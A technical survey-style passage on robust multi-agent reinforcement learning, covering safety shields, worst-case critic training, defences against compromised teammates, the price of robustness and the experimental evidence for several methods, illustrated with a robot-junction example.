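Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe for the whole uncertainty set. If the calculations are exact, the shield also permits every safe policy. This protection applies during and after learning if the ranges contain the true probabilities. In their tests, shields built from single best estimates often failed to meet the safety requirement when data were scarce. The robust shields met it but earned less reward, and with very few samples the ranges were sometimes too wide to build a shield.

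### Robust limits for several learners

Few papers combine an uncertainty set, safety limits and several learners. Ma and colleagues credit He and colleagues (2023) with the first such system, which moves electric vehicles to where riders need them, and describe many topics in the area as unexplored. Recent single-agent work includes *Fuz-RL* (2026), which divides the uncertainty set into graded levels, and *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), which handles long-run average costs without multipliers. Work on robust game theory, including *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, mostly defines the worst case by reward alone. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave shields for games to future work. Three of the five open problems in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues,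 2025) concern safety with several agents.

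## Training with worst-case evaluation

Developers can also use robust evaluation while a policy is still learning. Many learning algorithms have two parts, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*. The critic estimates the return from each action, and the actor shifts probability towards the actions with the highest estimates. In robust training, the critic estimates the worst-case return instead, and the rule for updating the actor usually stays the same.

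### One robust update

Let Q(s, a) be the critic's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate part of the way towards a target y:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [y − Q(s, a)]

Here β is the learning rate. The ordinary target is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the average of Q over the policy's actions in the next state. A robust critic uses

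y = r + γ min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ p(s′) V(s′)

where 𝒫ₛₐ contains the possible rows for that state and action. This is the robust Bellman operator again, applied to one state and action at a time. The actor then changes its parameters in the direction

[Q(s, a) − V(s)] × ∇ log π(a | s)

which makes an action more likely if its estimate is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below.

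At the junction, "go" has a robust value of 3.4 when the radius is 0.06. Suppose the critic starts from the nominal values, 7 for "go" and 4 for the detour, and β is 0.5. Three updates lower the estimate for "go" to 5.2, then 4.3, then 3.85. After each of the first two, the actor still makes "go" more likely because the estimate is above 4. Only after the third does it make the detour more likely. This is one reason to let the critic learn faster than the actor.

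The minimum in the target is the difficult part, because a large system can rarely compute it exactly at every step. Training methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

| What the method prepares for | What replaces the exact minimum | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changed dynamics | An estimate from samples, or the worst of a list of scenarios | The list may omit what happens in reality |
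| Harmful actions by teammates | The most harmful nearby actions, judged by the critic | A nearby search can miss worse actions further away |
| One attacker or a population | Policies trained to lower the team's return | Weak attackers make the score too high |
| Attackers in general | A penalty added to the reward | The penalty may not match the damage |

### The early methods

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. They alternated between training an agent and training an opponent that disturbed it. With several agents, the developer also has to decide which of them might cause harm.

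M3DDPG (2019) treats all of an agent's teammates as potential attackers. It extends MADDPG, a standard algorithm in which each agent's critic takes everybody's actions as input. When M3DDPG computes the target, it moves the teammates' next actions b′ a small step in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest:

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′, b′ − α ∇Q)

Here a′ is the agent's own next action, α sets the size of the step, and ∇Q is the slope of the critic with respect to the teammates' actions. One step takes little computation, but it can miss harmful changes in those actions. Suppose a teammate's steering error b gives a value of 10 − 20b². At b = 0 the slope is zero, so the step changes nothing, although an error of 0.5 would halve the value. A well-trained team is likely to be near such a peak, because its actions have already been adjusted during training to make the value high.

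Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), whose robust Markov games were discussed earlier, gave "nature" its own policy and trained it alongside the agents. ROMANCE (2023) evolves a population of attackers, each able to change only a limited number of actions.

### Working out which teammate is faulty

Agents that prepare for every teammate to turn harmful at once can become too cautious to cooperate. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that at most one agent is compromised in each episode and that the others don't know which. In a *Byzantine* failure, a component may do anything, because of a fault or an attack.

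Suppose B is compromised with probability 0.2, in which case it never yields. Otherwise, it follows its nominal policy. If A can't tell whether B is compromised, "go" has an expected reward of 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 50 = −4.4, so A does best to detour and get 4. If A could recognise a compromised B from its earlier behaviour, it would detour only when B is compromised and go otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4.

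In their method, EIR-MAPPO, each agent therefore keeps a *belief* b(θ), the probability that θ is the true list of compromised agents given what the agent has seen. The critic's target is roughly

y = r + γ Σ b(θ) V(s′ | θ)

where V(s′ | θ) is the value of the next state if the agents in θ follow the attacker's policy. The attacker learns at the same time and faster than the team, so that its policy stays close to the worst response. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that as an episode continues, acting on the belief becomes at least as good as acting on the initial probabilities. This is little help if an attacker behaves normally until the moment that matters.

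The EIR-MAPPO experiments used three tasks: a small matrix game, a foraging game in which agents must cooperate to collect food, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. For each task, five teams were trained from different random seeds, and each agent was attacked in turn. Besides newly trained attackers, the tests included random actions, corrupted observations and attackers trained against other methods. The baselines included M3DDPG, a version of EIR-MAPPO without beliefs, and MAPPO, the team version of PPO. EIR-MAPPO's average reward across these attacks was 5.8%, 5.9% and 25.5% higher than the baselines' in the three tasks, respectively.

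EIR-MAPPO was robust to corrupted observations even though it had never trained on them. RMAAC, a baseline trained on corrupted observations, failed against harmful actions. This difference makes sense because a false observation can only cause an agent to take a wrong action, and EIR-MAPPO's training already allows one agent to take any action. This reasoning applies to errors in one agent's observations, but not to errors that affect the whole team at once.

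### Attackers of different severity

EIR-MAPPO still assumes that a compromised agent does as much harm as it can. A robot with a loose wheel does less, and the best response to it may be different. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, prepare a team for attackers with unknown aims. Their method, BATPAL, sorts attackers by how much damage they do to a fixed reference team that trained without attacks:

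severity = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min)

V is the reference team's return with the attacker in place, V_max is its return without one, and V_min is its return under the worst attacker. In a StarCraft battle with five agents, Kazari and Dán set V_max to 15.3 and V_min to 4. If the range between these values is split into four equal levels, the mildest attackers leave the reference team with a return of at least 12.5, and the harshest reduce it to below 6.8.

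Each round of training works as follows:

1. Pick an agent and a severity level at random, or pick no attack.
2. Run that level's attacker against the current team and, separately, against the reference team.
3. Change the attacker so that the current team earns less, with a penalty that keeps its severity within the level.
4. Train a belief network to infer the compromised agent and the severity from each agent's observations.
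5. Update the critic and the team's policy, which takes the belief as an input.

The penalty in step 3 prevents the attackers from all converging on the same behaviour. Kazari and Dán prove that two attackers with different severities must differ in their actions by some minimum amount. They also prove a bound on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best response to the attacker it meets. For a policy trained against level k out of K, the regret is at most k/K times the gap between V_max and V_min. In the StarCraft battle, this bound is 2.8 for the mildest level and 11.3 for the harshest. At the harshest level the bound equals the whole gap, so it is no improvement on ordinary worst-case training. The proof also assumes that agents see the full state and have a separate policy for each level, but BATPAL trains one policy for all levels.

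The experiments used teams of three to ten agents in four tasks: two StarCraft battles, a foraging game and a game in which agents spread out to cover landmarks. The baselines were EIR-MAPPO, ordinary MAPPO, RAP (which uses a population of worst-case attackers) and Gen-Maxmin (which uses the attack budget of Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues). Three of the ten attackers, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, were new to every method. ACT's only objective is to lower the team's reward. The objectives of DYN-1 and DYN-2 also include looking normal, with more emphasis on this in DYN-2. The table gives the teams' win rates in the five-agent battle, including a separate test of ROMANCE.

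| Training method | No attack | ACT | DYN-1 | DYN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL | 98% | 72% | 52% | 71% |
| EIR-MAPPO | 96% | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| Gen-Maxmin | 98% | 22% | 12% | 57% |
| RAP | 94% | 20% | 21% | 74% |
| ROMANCE | 97% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| MAPPO | 96% | 0% | 10% | 38% |
| Separate team trained for each attacker | 100% | 75% | 83% | 90% |

Without an attack, the methods perform almost equally. Across the four tasks, BATPAL did better than EIR-MAPPO, Gen-Maxmin, RAP and MAPPO against these three attackers in 11 of 12 cases. Kazari and Dán note that the comparison is unfair to ROMANCE, which assumes attackers with a limited budget. ROMANCE's results still show what can happen when an attacker exceeds the limit used in training.

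Some of their conclusions are too strong. They write that BATPAL almost always does better than a robust baseline against the attacker that the baseline trained on, but it does so in only 7 of their 12 cases. They also describe its performance as almost free of regret, although a team trained specifically against DYN-1 won 31 percentage points more often.

Each win rate in the table except ROMANCE's is an average over 50 episodes per attacked agent, or 250 in this battle, so the sampling error is at most about six points. Small changes in training may affect win rates much more. BATPAL's win rate against ACT dropped from 72% to 16% when training used three severity levels instead of four.

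Removing the belief reduced that 72% to 33%. Kazari and Dán also replaced the learning attackers with four fixed ones, trained the same way as DYN-1 but with different trade-offs between doing damage and looking normal. The resulting team won only 14% of its games against DYN-1. Variety among the attackers is therefore not enough if they don't keep adapting to the team.

All three new attackers control a single agent, as in training. In the larger battle, which has ten agents, Kazari and Dán trained a version of BATPAL for three compromised agents. It won 10% of games against three agents controlled by DYN-1 and none against ACT.

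### A penalty in place of an attacker

A team can also become less dependent on its members without meeting any attackers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, change the reward at each step to

r − λ I(h; a)

where h is what the agents have seen and done so far, a is their joint action, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The *mutual information* I(h; a) measures how much the history reveals about the action. It is zero if the agents act in the same way whatever they have seen. They call the method MIR3.

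An agent that reacts strongly to its teammates can be misled by a faulty one. In one of Li, Guo and colleagues' StarCraft battles, a compromised marine walked away and drew two teammates after it, leaving a single marine to face three enemies. A penalty on mutual information discourages such reactions.

But it can also discourage useful ones. In an earlier example, the policy of going only if A's camera shows B slowing down is worth 9.7 and carries 0.29 bits of information about B. Always going is worth 7 and carries none. If λ is above about 9.4 per bit, always going has the higher penalised reward. If B then stopped yielding altogether, A would lose 50 every time, while a policy that used the camera would detour and earn 4.

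Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the penalised return is a lower bound on a measure of robustness, assuming all histories are equally likely. The measure is the sum of the team's normal return and its return under attack, plus terms for how randomly the agents act. With discrete actions and no negative rewards, this sum is at least as large as the normal return even if the team earns nothing under attack. The bound therefore guarantees very little about how the team performs under attack, and the evidence for MIR3 comes from its experiments.

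The 2023 preprint *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* describes tests of MIR3 on six StarCraft tasks. The researchers added MIR3 to MADDPG and to QMIX, another common algorithm for teams. They trained each team with five random seeds, froze it, and trained a new worst-case attacker in place of each agent in turn. Old attackers are a poor substitute for newly trained ones, as the Go defences showed. MIR3 was more robust than the baselines in all six tasks and with both algorithms. The baselines included M3DDPG where it applied.

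MIR3 was trained without any of these attacks, so the results are better evidence about unfamiliar attackers than a test against attackers used in training would be. But the researchers chose λ after comparing normal and attacked performance in one of the battles. This choice matters because both collapsed when λ was above 0.0005.

MIR3 also adds little training time. In a task where ten robots gather in one place, training took 0.63 seconds per epoch, compared with 0.61 for ordinary MADDPG and between 1.57 and 2.82 for the robust baselines. The researchers then ran the same task on ten small physical robots in an arena two metres square, where MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward than the best baseline. They had trained both the team and the attackers in simulation, so the physical test covered real sensor and motor errors but not an attacker that had adapted to the real robots. Li, Xu and colleagues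 later reported an advantage in simulated quadrotor control as well.

According to the preprint, MIR3 may do worse than direct training against attackers when there are only a few possible threats, as in a team with one vulnerable robot and a known fault.

### Sorting packages

In an Amazon sorting warehouse, robots carry packages to chutes, and each chute serves one destination at a time. If a destination has too few chutes, its packages go round again (recirculation). In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that assigns chutes during the day. Each destination is an agent that can request up to ten new chutes per step, and an optimiser selects the best combination of requests that fits the available chutes.

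The uncertainty was in the mix of arriving packages, meaning how many arrive for each destination at each time. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues kept the total daily volume fixed. They sorted four years of data into 21 groups by week and estimated an arrival distribution for each. Their uncertainty set contains these distributions and all mixtures of them. Because the expected reward of a mixture is the average of the groups' rewards, the lowest expected reward always occurs in one of the 21 groups. The critic's target for each state and action is therefore, in its simplest form,

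y = min over groups g of (expected reward under g) + γ × (best value in the next state)

Training was still slow when it simulated all 21 groups at every step, taking about 924 hours on a machine with 64 virtual processors. A second network was therefore trained to predict the immediate reward under each group, and the group with the lowest predicted reward was used instead.

The weakness of this shortcut is that the group that causes the most recirculation in the next five minutes may not be the worst for the rest of the day. In the full-size warehouse, the arrivals also affect the next state, and Liu, Iloglu and colleagues use the same group for both the reward and the next state. This can make the target slightly too high. They measured an error of less than 0.57%.

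All the results come from simulation. The full-size version had 187 chutes and 120 destinations, and each episode covered 11 hours. On new arrivals drawn from the 21 groups, the robust policy's recirculation rate was on average 80% lower than that of an ordinary policy trained on the fourth year alone.

Much of this gain may come from the additional data, because the robust policy trained on all four years. The reduction averaged about 94% in the first year's groups and 62% in the fourth year's. In two of the fourth year's groups, the robust policy sorted 1% and 6% fewer packages than the ordinary one.

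A smaller simulation with ten chutes allows a fairer comparison because both policies trained on the same nine arrival patterns. The table shows the average share of packages that recirculated.

| Training | Recirculation rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.16% |
| Robust method with a randomly chosen pattern | 1.56% |
| Robust method with the predicted worst pattern | 0.56% |
| Robust method with an exhaustive search | 0.55% |
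| Separate policy for each pattern | 0.53% |

Looking for the worst pattern reduced recirculation by about three quarters without additional kinds of data, and the prediction did almost as well as the exhaustive search. Most of these tests used new samples from familiar patterns. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues also report good results on patterns outside the uncertainty set, but those patterns differed only in the mix of arrivals. The tests did not cover a blocked aisle or a group of broken robots.

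### Whether robustness carries over

Nobody can train a team on every possible disturbance, so it matters whether a team that withstands one kind will withstand another. The largest study of this question is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It reports 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, using five random seeds and 34 training configurations. The tasks involve robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids.

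All the teams were trained without any disturbances and then tested under 13 kinds of disturbance. Six corrupted the agents' observations, six changed their actions and one varied physical properties such as mass. The disturbances to observations and actions ranged from random noise to trained attackers, and affected either one agent strongly or all agents weakly.

A team's score under one kind of disturbance predicted its score under a similar kind much better than its score under a different kind. Scores under disturbances to one agent were also poor predictors of scores under disturbances to all agents, and vice versa. Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't generalise across these categories and describe the categories as uncorrelated. Their statistical tests support the weaker claim that correlations between categories are lower than correlations within them.

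The study also doesn't test teams trained against one disturbance and then exposed to another. It shows that a team that happens to withstand noisy actions may not withstand noisy observations. RMAAC's failure against harmful actions and ROMANCE's collapse against attackers without a budget are more direct evidence of the effect of robust training.

The evidence on EIR-MAPPO is mixed. Li, Mao and colleagues say it remains vulnerable to observation errors, but the original paper, which shares several authors with theirs, reported that it handled them well. Both can be true, because a team trained with EIR-MAPPO may do better under such errors than teams trained with other methods and still lose much of its reward.

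Teams that performed well under normal conditions also tended to handle mild disturbances better, but the link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Li, Mao and colleagues also measured *resilience*, which they define as the return a team earns after a disturbance has ended, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. Under severe disturbances, resilience was only weakly related to robustness. For example, a drone team may fly well in constant wind but be unable to regroup after one strong gust.

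Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents against a broader kind of failure, using attacks that change observations and actions to disrupt coordination rather than to minimize return directly. They report better results than earlier robust methods under a range of attacks and when some teammates are missing.

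Comparisons between training methods also depend on ordinary settings such as learning rates. Li, Mao and colleagues found that in 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings affected results more than the choice of algorithm did. A critic that learned faster than the actor improved normal performance, robustness and resilience. Using one shared network for all agents, as BATPAL does, often made all three worse. Better settings raised average robustness by 35% for the ordinary algorithms and by 66% for ERNIE, a robust training method. A new method can therefore appear more robust than a baseline partly because its developers tuned it better.

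These improvements may not carry over to new disturbances either. Li, Mao and colleagues chose the best settings for each task using scores that included performance under the 13 disturbances. For early stopping, one of their recommendations, they saved the version of each team with the best combined score for normal performance, robustness and resilience. Developers can do the same only for disturbances they have thought to simulate.

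## Conservatism and lost performance

Preparing a policy for disturbances can lower its return when none occur. The *price of robustness* is the nominal return that an agent gives up to raise its floor. The phrase comes from the title of a 2004 paper by Bertsimas and Sim on optimisation with uncertain data. Let π_N be the policy with the highest nominal return, π_R the policy with the highest robust value, and P̂ the nominal model. The price is

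R(π_N, P̂) − R(π_R, P̂)

The lost performance can't be negative, because no policy does better than π_N in the nominal model. In exchange, the agent gets a robust value at least as high as that of π_N.

With a radius of 0.06, "go" at the junction has a nominal return of 7 and a robust value of 3.4, while the detour scores 4 on both measures. Choosing the detour therefore lowers the nominal return by 3 and raises the worst-case return by 0.6. If A's engineers gave the worst case probability w and the nominal model probability 1 − w, the detour would have the higher expected return only if w were above 3/3.6, or about 83%.

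A low robust value reduces average performance only if it changes what A does. At a radius of 0.03, the worst-case value of "go" is only 5.2, but A still goes and still averages 7 when B behaves as modelled. The loss stays at 0 until the radius passes 0.05, when A switches to the detour and the loss jumps to 3. If B's failure rate never rises by more than two percentage points, engineers who pick a radius of 0.06 instead of 0.02 give up 3 per crossing with no benefit.

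Better evidence about B would correct a radius that is too large, but it wouldn't help if the uncertainty set contains combinations of errors that can't occur together, or if the lowest return is the wrong way to score a well-chosen set.

### Errors that rarely coincide

Suppose A has to pass 20 separate junctions, each with its own robot B, and the radius is 0.10 at every one. A robot's failure rate can then be as high as 0.15, which lowers the value of "go" from 7 to 1. Going at every junction is worth

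- 20 × 7 = 140 in the nominal model;
- 20 × 1 = 20 if all the robots may misbehave;
- 18 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 128 if at most two may misbehave.

Detouring at all 20 junctions is worth 80. A should do this with a rectangular set, but should go at every junction if at most two can be bad. Each further bad junction lowers the value of going by 6, so detouring is better only if more than ten can go wrong on the same trip.

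In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) proposed limits of this kind. Each state has its own set of possible rows, as in an s-rectangular model, but at most D states may depart from their nominal rows. Setting D to 0 gives the nominal model, and setting it to the number of states gives the ordinary rectangular model.

They also give a formula for choosing D. Suppose that states depart from the nominal model independently, that m is the expected number of departures, and that the evaluator accepts a probability δ of exceeding the limit. With L = log(1/δ), it is enough to take

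D = m + (L/3) × [1 + √(1 + 18m/L)]

If each of the 20 robots misbehaves with probability 2%, then m = 0.4. For δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 3.2, so the evaluator can allow for three bad junctions and report a floor of 122. The formula is conservative here, since the exact binomial probability of at most two bad junctions is 99.3%.

Mannor and colleagues list as an advantage that their approach needs no information about how the parameters are distributed, but this way of choosing D requires the 2% figure and assumes that faults are independent. If all 20 robots run the same software and a faulty update has a 2% chance of affecting them all, the expected number of bad junctions is still 0.4, but A's return on the day of the faulty update is 20, far below the reported floor. Independent faults would almost never lower the return that much. A limit on the number of errors is therefore easier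 to defend when the other agents come from different suppliers.

How hard such a limit makes the calculation depends on when the adversary chooses the bad states. If it must fix them before the run starts, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's parameters can vary only along a line between two points. The problem becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. If the adversary can instead choose as the run unfolds, one adds the number of departures it has left to the state and works backwards. For the policy of always going, with n junctions ahead and d departures left,

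W(n, d) = min{ 7 + W(n − 1, d), 1 + W(n − 1, d − 1) }

with only the first option when d = 0. Starting from W(0, d) = 0, this gives W(20, 2) = 128. The limit makes the table of values D + 1 times as large, which is usually affordable.

The limit can also apply to the total size of the errors. Mannor and colleagues let a small departure use up a fraction of the budget. A rise of 0.01 in the failure rate is a tenth of the radius, so a budget of 2 covers 20 junctions with such a rise. Each rise lowers performance by 0.6, so the floor is again 128.

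Grand-Clément points out that the version that unfolds over time assumes the agent knows how many departures have already happened. Agents in most robust models see only states, and a state rarely reveals which probabilities produced it. A can't tell from a collision at the junction whether B's failure rate was 5% or 15%. Mannor and colleagues have in mind visible events, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or outcomes that would be very unlikely under the nominal model. The assumption matters only for policies that react to the count. An evaluator can compute the floor of a policy that ignores the count, such as always going, even if A sees only states.

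In one simulation, a shop orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but on randomly chosen rush days, 20 come at once. The simulation tested policies computed for different assumed numbers of rushes, running each 100,000 times. Policies prepared for about the expected number of rushes did nearly as well as one given the true probability of a rush. Policies that assumed no rushes or allowed for one every day did worse. The simulated rushes were independent, as the theory requires, so the test provides little evidence about rushes with a common cause, such as a holiday.

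The same method of calculation also works for a wider family, the *k-rectangular* sets. Once the agent has learned the true rows in some states, fewer possibilities may remain for the other states. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, the agent could be left with at most k different sets of possibilities. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because learning the rows in one state doesn't narrow down those in another. A limit of D departures gives k = D + 1, because the remaining possibilities depend only on how many departures are left. If the road is either wet everywhere or dry everywhere, k is 3, because the agent may know that it is wet, know that it is dry, or not know yet.

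One can solve a k-rectangular problem by adding a label for the current set of possibilities to the state, which makes the problem at most k times as large. But k can be huge. With ten candidate models, the observations so far might rule out any combination except all ten, so k can reach 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023. Grand-Clément adds that the method again requires the agent to observe past rows and assumes each state occurs at most once in a run, and that it's unclear how to extend it to tasks with no fixed end.

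### Scores other than the minimum

Even when the range of possibilities is right, the minimum uses only one point in it. In the single-junction example, B's collision rate q lies anywhere between 0 and 0.15, so the value of "Go", 10 − 60q, ranges from 10 down to 1. The table compares five ways of scoring the two choices.

| Score | "Go" | Detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return (q = 0.05) | 7 | 4 | Go |
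| Lowest return | 1 | 4 | Detour |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 3 | 6 | Go |
| Half nominal, half lowest return | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Average return, with all rates equally likely | 5.5 | 4 | Go |

Regret here is how much A falls short of the better choice for the true value of q. Going is a mistake only when q is above 0.10, and its regret is at most 4 − 1 = 3. Detouring has a regret of 10 − 4 = 6 when q is 0. If A may also randomise, going with probability 2/3 reduces the largest regret to 2.

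Unlike the minimum return, regret counts missed opportunities as well as losses. But it depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose A could also wait and pass behind B, earning 60 if B doesn't yield and nothing otherwise. At q = 0.15 waiting is worth 9, so the maximum regret of going rises to 8. Waiting has a maximum regret of 10, because it earns nothing at q = 0, while the detour's stays at 6. Adding the option to wait therefore makes the detour the option with the lowest maximum regret, even though A doesn't wait. Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good return, because a policy can come close to the best available return in an environment where every policy does badly.

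A weighted average of the nominal and lowest returns makes the trade-off explicit. If the lowest return has weight w, "go" is worth 7 − 6w, and A should go whenever w is below one half. Xu and Mannor studied this trade-off in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006). When only the rewards are uncertain, their method computes every policy for which neither the nominal nor the lowest return can improve without lowering the other. A designer can then see how much nominal return is lost with each increase in the lowest return. They also showed that when the transitions are uncertain too, the best policy for a given weight may need memory.

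The right weights change during a run. Suppose A gives equal weight to a model in which B fails to yield 5% of the time and one in which it fails 15% of the time. If B then fails to yield, A should give the second model three times the weight of the first from then on, because that event was three times as likely in the second model. The right weights can therefore differ between two runs that reach the same state by different routes.

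Another option is to let the adversary choose any kernel but charge it more for kernels further from the nominal one. Some researchers call this a *soft-robust* problem, though Grand-Clément notes that others use the name for averaging over several models. At the junction, suppose that raising B's failure rate by x costs the adversary 600x². The score for "go" is the minimum over x of

7 − 60x + 600x²

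which is 5.5, at x = 0.05. This number isn't a floor, because the expected return is only 4 when the rate rises by 0.05. It does give a graded guarantee, however. For every x, the return of "go" is at least 5.5 − 600x², so the guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows and doesn't stop at a fixed radius.

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a probability for each possible model and updates these probabilities with data. The evaluator can then use them to build an uncertainty set or to take an average. In an earlier example, A crossed 100 times without a collision. If all collision rates were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 95% chance that the rate is below 2.9%. The worst case in that range gives "go" a value of 8.2, almost the same as the confidence limit gave. The average over all rates gives 9.4. It is less pessimistic because it includes all the rates instead of only the worst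 one in the range, but it can be too high or too low if the starting probabilities were poor.

### Policies that adapt after deployment

A policy that learns about its environment after deployment need not prepare equally for every environment in the set. Under the worst-case objective, agents often have no reason to learn, because the best policy for a rectangular set may ignore the past. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) instead maximise average return over the models that fit a fixed dataset. They illustrate the difference with a choice between two slot machines, one that pays out half the time and one that never appears in the data. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the familiar machine. Their Bayesian agent, which maximises the average, briefly tries the other machine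 and then keeps the better of the two.

Suppose the agent plays 100 times and uses ten of those plays to test the unfamiliar machine. If that machine pays out 30% of the time, the agent loses about 2 of the 50 payouts it would otherwise expect. If the machine pays out 90% of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent wins about 90 times.

Ni and colleagues built an algorithm, NEUBAY, on this principle. It trains several models on the data and lets an agent with memory practise in simulated runs, each using one of the models, so that the agent learns to work out which kind of environment it is in. Across 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well overall as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best when the data came from poor policies, or when the data were of medium quality and covered a moderate range of actions.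 This makes sense, because an agent gains little from cautiously staying close to the behaviour in a poor dataset.

Trial and error is much more dangerous at a junction than at a slot machine. If B's failure rate is 15%, 20 trial crossings will, on average, cause three collisions and earn A 60 less than detouring would. Even then, A may not have enough evidence to tell a 15% failure rate from a 5% one. Adaptation is most useful when A can learn from signs it can observe safely, such as whether B slows down for other vehicles.

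Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, give the agent less freedom to adapt. They study attackers who corrupt the agent's observations, and argue that defences built for the strongest attack are overcautious against weak ones. They aim for low regret, meaning that over many episodes the agent does nearly as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this against every attacker if the comparison includes all policies and the regret bound must grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their method therefore limits the agent to a small set of policies prepared during training, and switches between them according to the rewards they bring.

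With N prepared policies, T episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode relative to the best policy in the set is at most

2H √(N log N / T)

With five policies, the bound is 18% of the highest possible return after 1,000 episodes and 1.8% after 100,000. The agent may still fall short of a better policy that isn't in the set. The bound also applies to averages, so it doesn't rule out severe losses before the agent switches.

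### What the experiments measured

Ghosh and colleagues measured how much performance is lost to robustness in a four-agent game, using RoMEX, their algorithm for learning from live interaction. Each agent chooses a safe or a risky action. As more agents choose the risky action, the possible reward rises, but so does the chance of falling into a trap and getting nothing. If a fraction f of the agents choose the risky action, the probability of the trap is (0.6 + σ)f, where σ is 0 in training and measures the shift in the dynamics during testing.

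One experiment compared RoMEX trained with a total variation (TV) radius of 0.3 (the robust team) with the same learner at radius 0 (the ordinary team), using three random seeds and 200 test episodes per seed. Without a shift, the robust team's return was 0.338, about 14% lower than the ordinary team's 0.392. At a shift of σ = 0.4, the robust team's return was 0.277 and the ordinary team's was 0.063. The two did equally well at a shift of about 0.1. If the only possibilities were no shift and a shift of 0.4, the robust team would have the higher average return when the probability of the shift was above about 20%. At the junction, this threshold was 83%.

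A shift of 0.4 is larger than the training radius but can still leave the dynamics inside the uncertainty set. The probability of the trap rises by σf, so if only half the agents take the risk, it rises by 0.2, which is within the radius. If all four take the risk at σ = 0.4, the trap is certain. A cautious team is therefore less exposed to this particular shift.

Ghosh and colleagues then varied the training radius, with 50 test episodes per seed. The table gives average returns with the reported spreads.

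| Training radius | Return with no shift | Return at a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary learner) | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

A radius of 0.1 brings most of the benefit, and radii of 0.2 and above do not differ meaningfully. The spreads are too wide to establish the nominal loss. If they describe variation between single episodes, which is the more favourable reading, the difference between 0.366 and 0.336 is still smaller than its standard error of about 0.04, but the gain under the shift is far larger than chance would produce. If the spreads describe variation between the three seeds, even that gain is uncertain.

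The amount of performance lost also depends on the algorithm. A robust method that keeps a table of estimated transition probabilities, trained at the same radius of 0.3, had a return of about 0.367 without a shift, so it lost less performance than RoMEX. Its return fell to 0.156 at the largest shift, where RoMEX performed better. All the learners in these tests chose their policies separately, without the step that computes an equilibrium in the theoretical version of RoMEX. The experiment therefore tests robust value estimates in a small game, not the complete algorithm.

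Some single-agent studies report much larger losses. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking and running robots against attacks on their observations. The table shows each method's return without an attack and, in brackets, its lowest average return under six kinds of attack.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Milder adversary |
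|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 (79) | 2,101 (1,001) | 3,684 (1,340) |
| Walker2d | 4,662 (336) | 2,095 (1,270) | 4,732 (2,699) |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 (−213) | 1,412 (1,079) | 4,837 (3,181) |
| Ant | 5,381 (−3,107) | 1,709 (1,648) | 5,024 (2,825) |

Worst-case training cut the normal return by 32% to 72%. Yet in the setting that Li and colleagues analyse, no permitted attack changes which action is best, so the same policy is optimal with and without attacks, and the price of robustness as defined above is 0. They attribute the loss to training, where the strongest adversary lowers the return of so many intermediate policies that gradual improvement gets stuck at a poor one. In a toy problem with two states, about a third of starting policies got stuck this way.

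The proposed remedy combines some ordinary training with training against an adversary that tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible, instead of minimising its return. This removed most of the performance loss and also improved results under the worst of the six attacks for all four robots. A developer who sees a large drop in normal performance should therefore check the training method before accepting the drop as necessary for safety. The attacks changed the robots' observations but not the dynamics, so the percentages don't carry over to the robust values defined earlier.

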